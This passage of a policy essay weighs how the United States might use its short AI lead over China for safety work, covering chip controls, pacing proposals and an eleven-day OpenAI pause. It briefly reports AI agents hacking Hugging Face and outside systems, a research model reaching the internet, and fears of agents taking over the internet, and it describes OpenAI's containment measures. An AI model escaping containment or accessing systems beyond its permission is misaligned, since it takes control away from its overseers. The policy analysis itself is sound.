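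A slowdown is also easier to bear because AI is advancing so quickly. Kokotajlo points out that AI at half its current pace would still be one of the fastest technological changes in history. A month of safety work could also achieve more late in AI development, when AI systems can do much of it. He thinks three months is nowhere near enough to make superintelligence safe, and that even a decade might not be enough for human researchers alone. With a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed, he thinks a few years could plausibly be enough. A leader would therefore want to save its lead until AI can help with safety work but is not yet too dangerous to use. Nobody knows when that will be, or whether it will happen at all.

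A pause may also be easy to reverse. Companies would keep building data centres for their customers, so anyone who resumed the race would have far more computing power than before. In Kokotajlo's example, a country that was a year away from superintelligence when it paused in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033. The leader therefore gives up less by pausing, because it could catch up quickly if it resumed, but a breakout becomes more frightening for everyone else. Soviet weapons designers had a backlog of ideas to test in 1961, but an AI company would have much more computing power as well as a backlog.

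*AI 2040* proposes that the United States and China should each be able to destroy the data centres the other builds after the deal. The chips could require a regular code from the other country to keep working. Or each country could build its data centres abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. The ABM Treaty also kept the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable to each other, but it didn't require either to let the other disable its technology.

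### What if safety costs little?

All of this assumes that safety takes a lot of time. If it doesn't, a short lead may be enough. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if full precautions require one month instead of ten, a leader three months ahead takes all of them, however hostile its rival is.

Some useful measures appear to require little money or delay. *AI 2040* estimates that equipment for verifying an agreement would initially cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre. A safety rule that slowed American companies by 5% would shorten the lead by only 0.6 months per year.

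Kokotajlo's own suggestion for a first step would use up more of the lead. He thinks AI companies now use perhaps half of their computing power for research and training, and would like a rule that cut this to 20%. He guesses that this would slow American progress by 25 to 50%, so the United States would lose three to six months of its lead each year if China kept its current pace. But he doubts China would keep that pace, because Chinese companies copy so much from American ones. If the United States fell to half speed and China to three-quarters, the United States would lose three months a year, which is still most of the measured lead.

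He also doubts that the measures requiring little delay are enough. Seat belts and airbags add to the price of a car, whereas he expects that making superintelligence safe will mean stopping several times and restarting some training runs from scratch. Nobody has built superintelligence, so there is no good evidence on how much delay this would require. A government does not have to settle that question before it adopts the quicker measures, because even a three-month lead can provide enough time for them.

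## How the United States has treated its AI lead, 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022 the American government has mostly tried to extend its lead in AI by limiting China's access to computer chips. Calls to slow American development have come mainly from the staff and heads of AI companies. By early December 2026 Congress had not enacted any of them.

### Slowing China down

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring companies to get a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Its stated reasons were Chinese military modernisation and human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim. He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

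US controls on chip exports resemble General Groves's attempt to buy up the world's uranium in the 1940s, which failed because the Soviet Union found its own ore. China is trying to make its own chips but has so far had less success than the Soviet Union did with uranium. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI company Anthropic, cites an estimate that the Chinese firm Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and wants stricter controls, so it has a stake in showing that the controls work.

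Chinese companies have also found ways around the controls. American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Some companies rented chips abroad, because the law covered sales of chips but not their use over the internet. Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models this way in South-East Asia.

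On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' renting of advanced chips. Such chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day President Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen.

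The US government has also sometimes loosened its export controls. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese buyers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The deal gave up part of the American lead for money, and it gave no extra time for safety work because American companies did not slow down.

Biden's 2023 order on AI came closer to regulating American developers. It required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests, but set no limit on how fast they could develop AI. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and six months later his government published an AI strategy called *Winning the Race*.

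### Employees and chief executives ask for a slowdown

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were asking more for the means to slow down, which any agreement would need, than for an immediate slowdown.

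Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further on 12 September. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He had since changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and AI agents at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

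The other big laboratories quickly agreed. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours all four of the largest had endorsed a slower pace.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require companies to assess the risks of each new model and admit outside evaluators, and would let the government block a dangerous release or training run. It also proposed a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a much more capable model to help build the next one.

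Amodei's proposed waiting period would directly slow one part of AI development, but it would not in itself stop the company from selling the new model. Most Cold War limits instead restricted deployment and left laboratories free to continue their work.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle values from a very uncertain model. If Chinese companies kept up their pace, the first delay would use up two-thirds of a three-month lead, and the second would use up all of it.

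Anthropic has started with smaller measures. It promised not to use a new frontier model for research on more capable AI during the first 14 days after training, and it delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Lifland expects the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, to postpone the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. He thinks the six-week delay postpones them by only two or three days, because the rest of the research continued.

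Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the new offer, he revised the slower speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

Other industry leaders supported limits in the same week. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for companies to prove their safeguards before each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

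David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies shape to keep out small ones. He argued that a big laboratory could absorb the fixed costs of testing and auditing, while businesses with many small custom models could not. This objection is reasonable against a badly drafted law but weaker against the waiting period, which would bind only companies whose models were well ahead of existing ones.

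Some people who want AI regulation also distrust the companies promoting it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is wrong to reject regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that officials were losing patience with AI executives and saw them as a political liability.

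### Can the United States protect its lead and slow down?

Four months before Amodei's September essay, Anthropic, his company, published its paper on staying ahead of China. It wanted the government to close loopholes in the chip controls, stop Chinese companies from copying American models and promote American AI abroad. It thought these measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The paper does not propose slowing American companies.

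Anthropic makes a safety argument for the American lead. It says that if Chinese companies are close behind, American ones will feel pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. It also expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States has a large advantage.

Protecting the lead and slowing down are arithmetically compatible, because anything that slows China lets the United States slow down while losing less of its lead. If the United States slowed to half speed and China kept its normal pace, a four-month lead would last eight months. If chip controls held China to 70% of that pace, the lead would last 20 months, and at 50% it would not shrink.

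Nobody knows how much the controls slow China. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double if it loses foreign chips entirely. Its models might then improve about half as fast, if each release brought the same improvement as before.

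Amodei now combines the two policies, seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei backs three bills on chips and argues that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He also wrote in September that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. That is true of the lead over China only if something slows Chinese companies as much as American ones.

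Once a lead exists, someone has to decide to use it up, and that political decision is harder than the arithmetic. Anthropic's paper gives the government many other uses for the lead, including deterring aggression, setting international rules and winning customers, and each is a reason to keep it. Nixon's government used its lead in multiple-warhead missiles to deploy more of them.

Controls may also make China more hostile. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, if controls lengthened the lead by 50% but also raised the enmity between the sides by 50%, the leader would have no more time for precautions than it had without them.

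Lifland proposes the opposite order, in which the United States pauses AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiates. He thinks a deal with China is probably necessary because making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead will last. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

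The historical record offers little support for either Anthropic's May paper or Amodei's call to slow down. The Soviet Union repeatedly refused limits that would have kept it behind, which is a problem for Anthropic's idea of negotiating from far ahead. But it also kept building biological weapons after the United States had destroyed its own, so an American pause might not persuade China of anything. The paper and Amodei's call are compatible only if the government commits in advance to using part of the lead for safety, and neither document explains how to secure that commitment.

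### OpenAI stops for eleven days

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes it made. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also requires a review before staff can use a new model, and another before the public can.

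This was unilateral restraint in development, which is rare in the earlier cases, but it lasted only eleven days. That is about an eighth of the 93-day gap between the best American and Chinese models in December. OpenAI probably lost less than eleven days of progress, since stopping the largest models does not necessarily stop all research.

OpenAI had a strong selfish reason to stop, because it had just found a flaw in its own containment. It restarted once it had better barriers, which are much easier to build than AI that reliably does what people intend. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on 29 September, with the pause still in force, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more capable and independent, including a personal assistant. The same day, the New York Times reported that executives had dismissed safety warnings months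 before OpenAI's models began hacking outside systems.

The pause shows that a leading company can stop its largest training runs at short notice and restart them with better controls. It gives little evidence about whether a company would stop for a year, or whether a government would order it to.

### What Trump and Xi have committed to

Two days after Amodei's first call, Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Later that month he received Xi at the White House. Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). They still agreed on a channel for AI safety and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid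 AI tensions* (2026) that the dialogue was due to meet by November.

On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page accord with Trump, who called it "morally binding". It provides for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and promised not to "stifle" AI. Amodei signed, but called the accord only "a start".

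Trump then softened his tone. On 4 October he announced a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

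He met Xi in Shenzhen that day. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American account in an interview the next day. Reuters reported the interview, and AsiaOne carried the report as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In the table's American column, "joint guardrails" is Trump's phrase and the rest comes from Bessent.

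| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Both leaders agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | No mention |
| Other safety measures | Some "joint guardrails" are needed | Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control |
| Speed of development | American laboratories must keep their lead | No mention |
| Inspection | No mention | No mention |

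Xinhua attributes the remark about human control to Xi alone and reports no agreement on AI. Voice of America found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement from the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

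Even if both sides keep to it, the agreement limits only how armed forces use AI, so neither country would have to train less capable systems or train them more slowly. It may also not be very new, since Biden and Xi had already affirmed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The closest precedent

American AI policy most resembles the decision not to limit multiple warheads in 1969 and 1970. The United States knew it was ahead, advisers wanted both sides to stop while a limit could still work, and the White House preferred to keep its advantage. Bessent's claim that China is "probably many years behind" in chips recalls Kissinger's confidence that the American lead in warheads would last.

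The measured US lead in AI is a few months, compared with the lead of about five years it had in warheads. In 1970 a Senate vote forced Nixon to make Moscow some kind of proposal. Trump has faced no such vote, and his government has made China no public offer to limit the pace of development, not even one as one-sided as Baruch's seemed to Moscow. As in the hydrogen bomb debate, the requests in 2026 came from the people building the technology, but this time they included the heads of the organisations doing the work.

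No government is known to have slowed its own most advanced AI development for safety. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but it does not limit how fast they develop AI. Xi Jinping has called for safeguards but has not announced any slowdown of Chinese companies. The American government has deliberately slowed frontier development only in China, and the companies that paused in the United States did so voluntarily.

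This is still early evidence. VandeHei and Allen complain that there were "no new laws" eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, but Congress rarely passes a major law that quickly. Truman's government took ten months after Hiroshima to present the Baruch Plan. On 3 December Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
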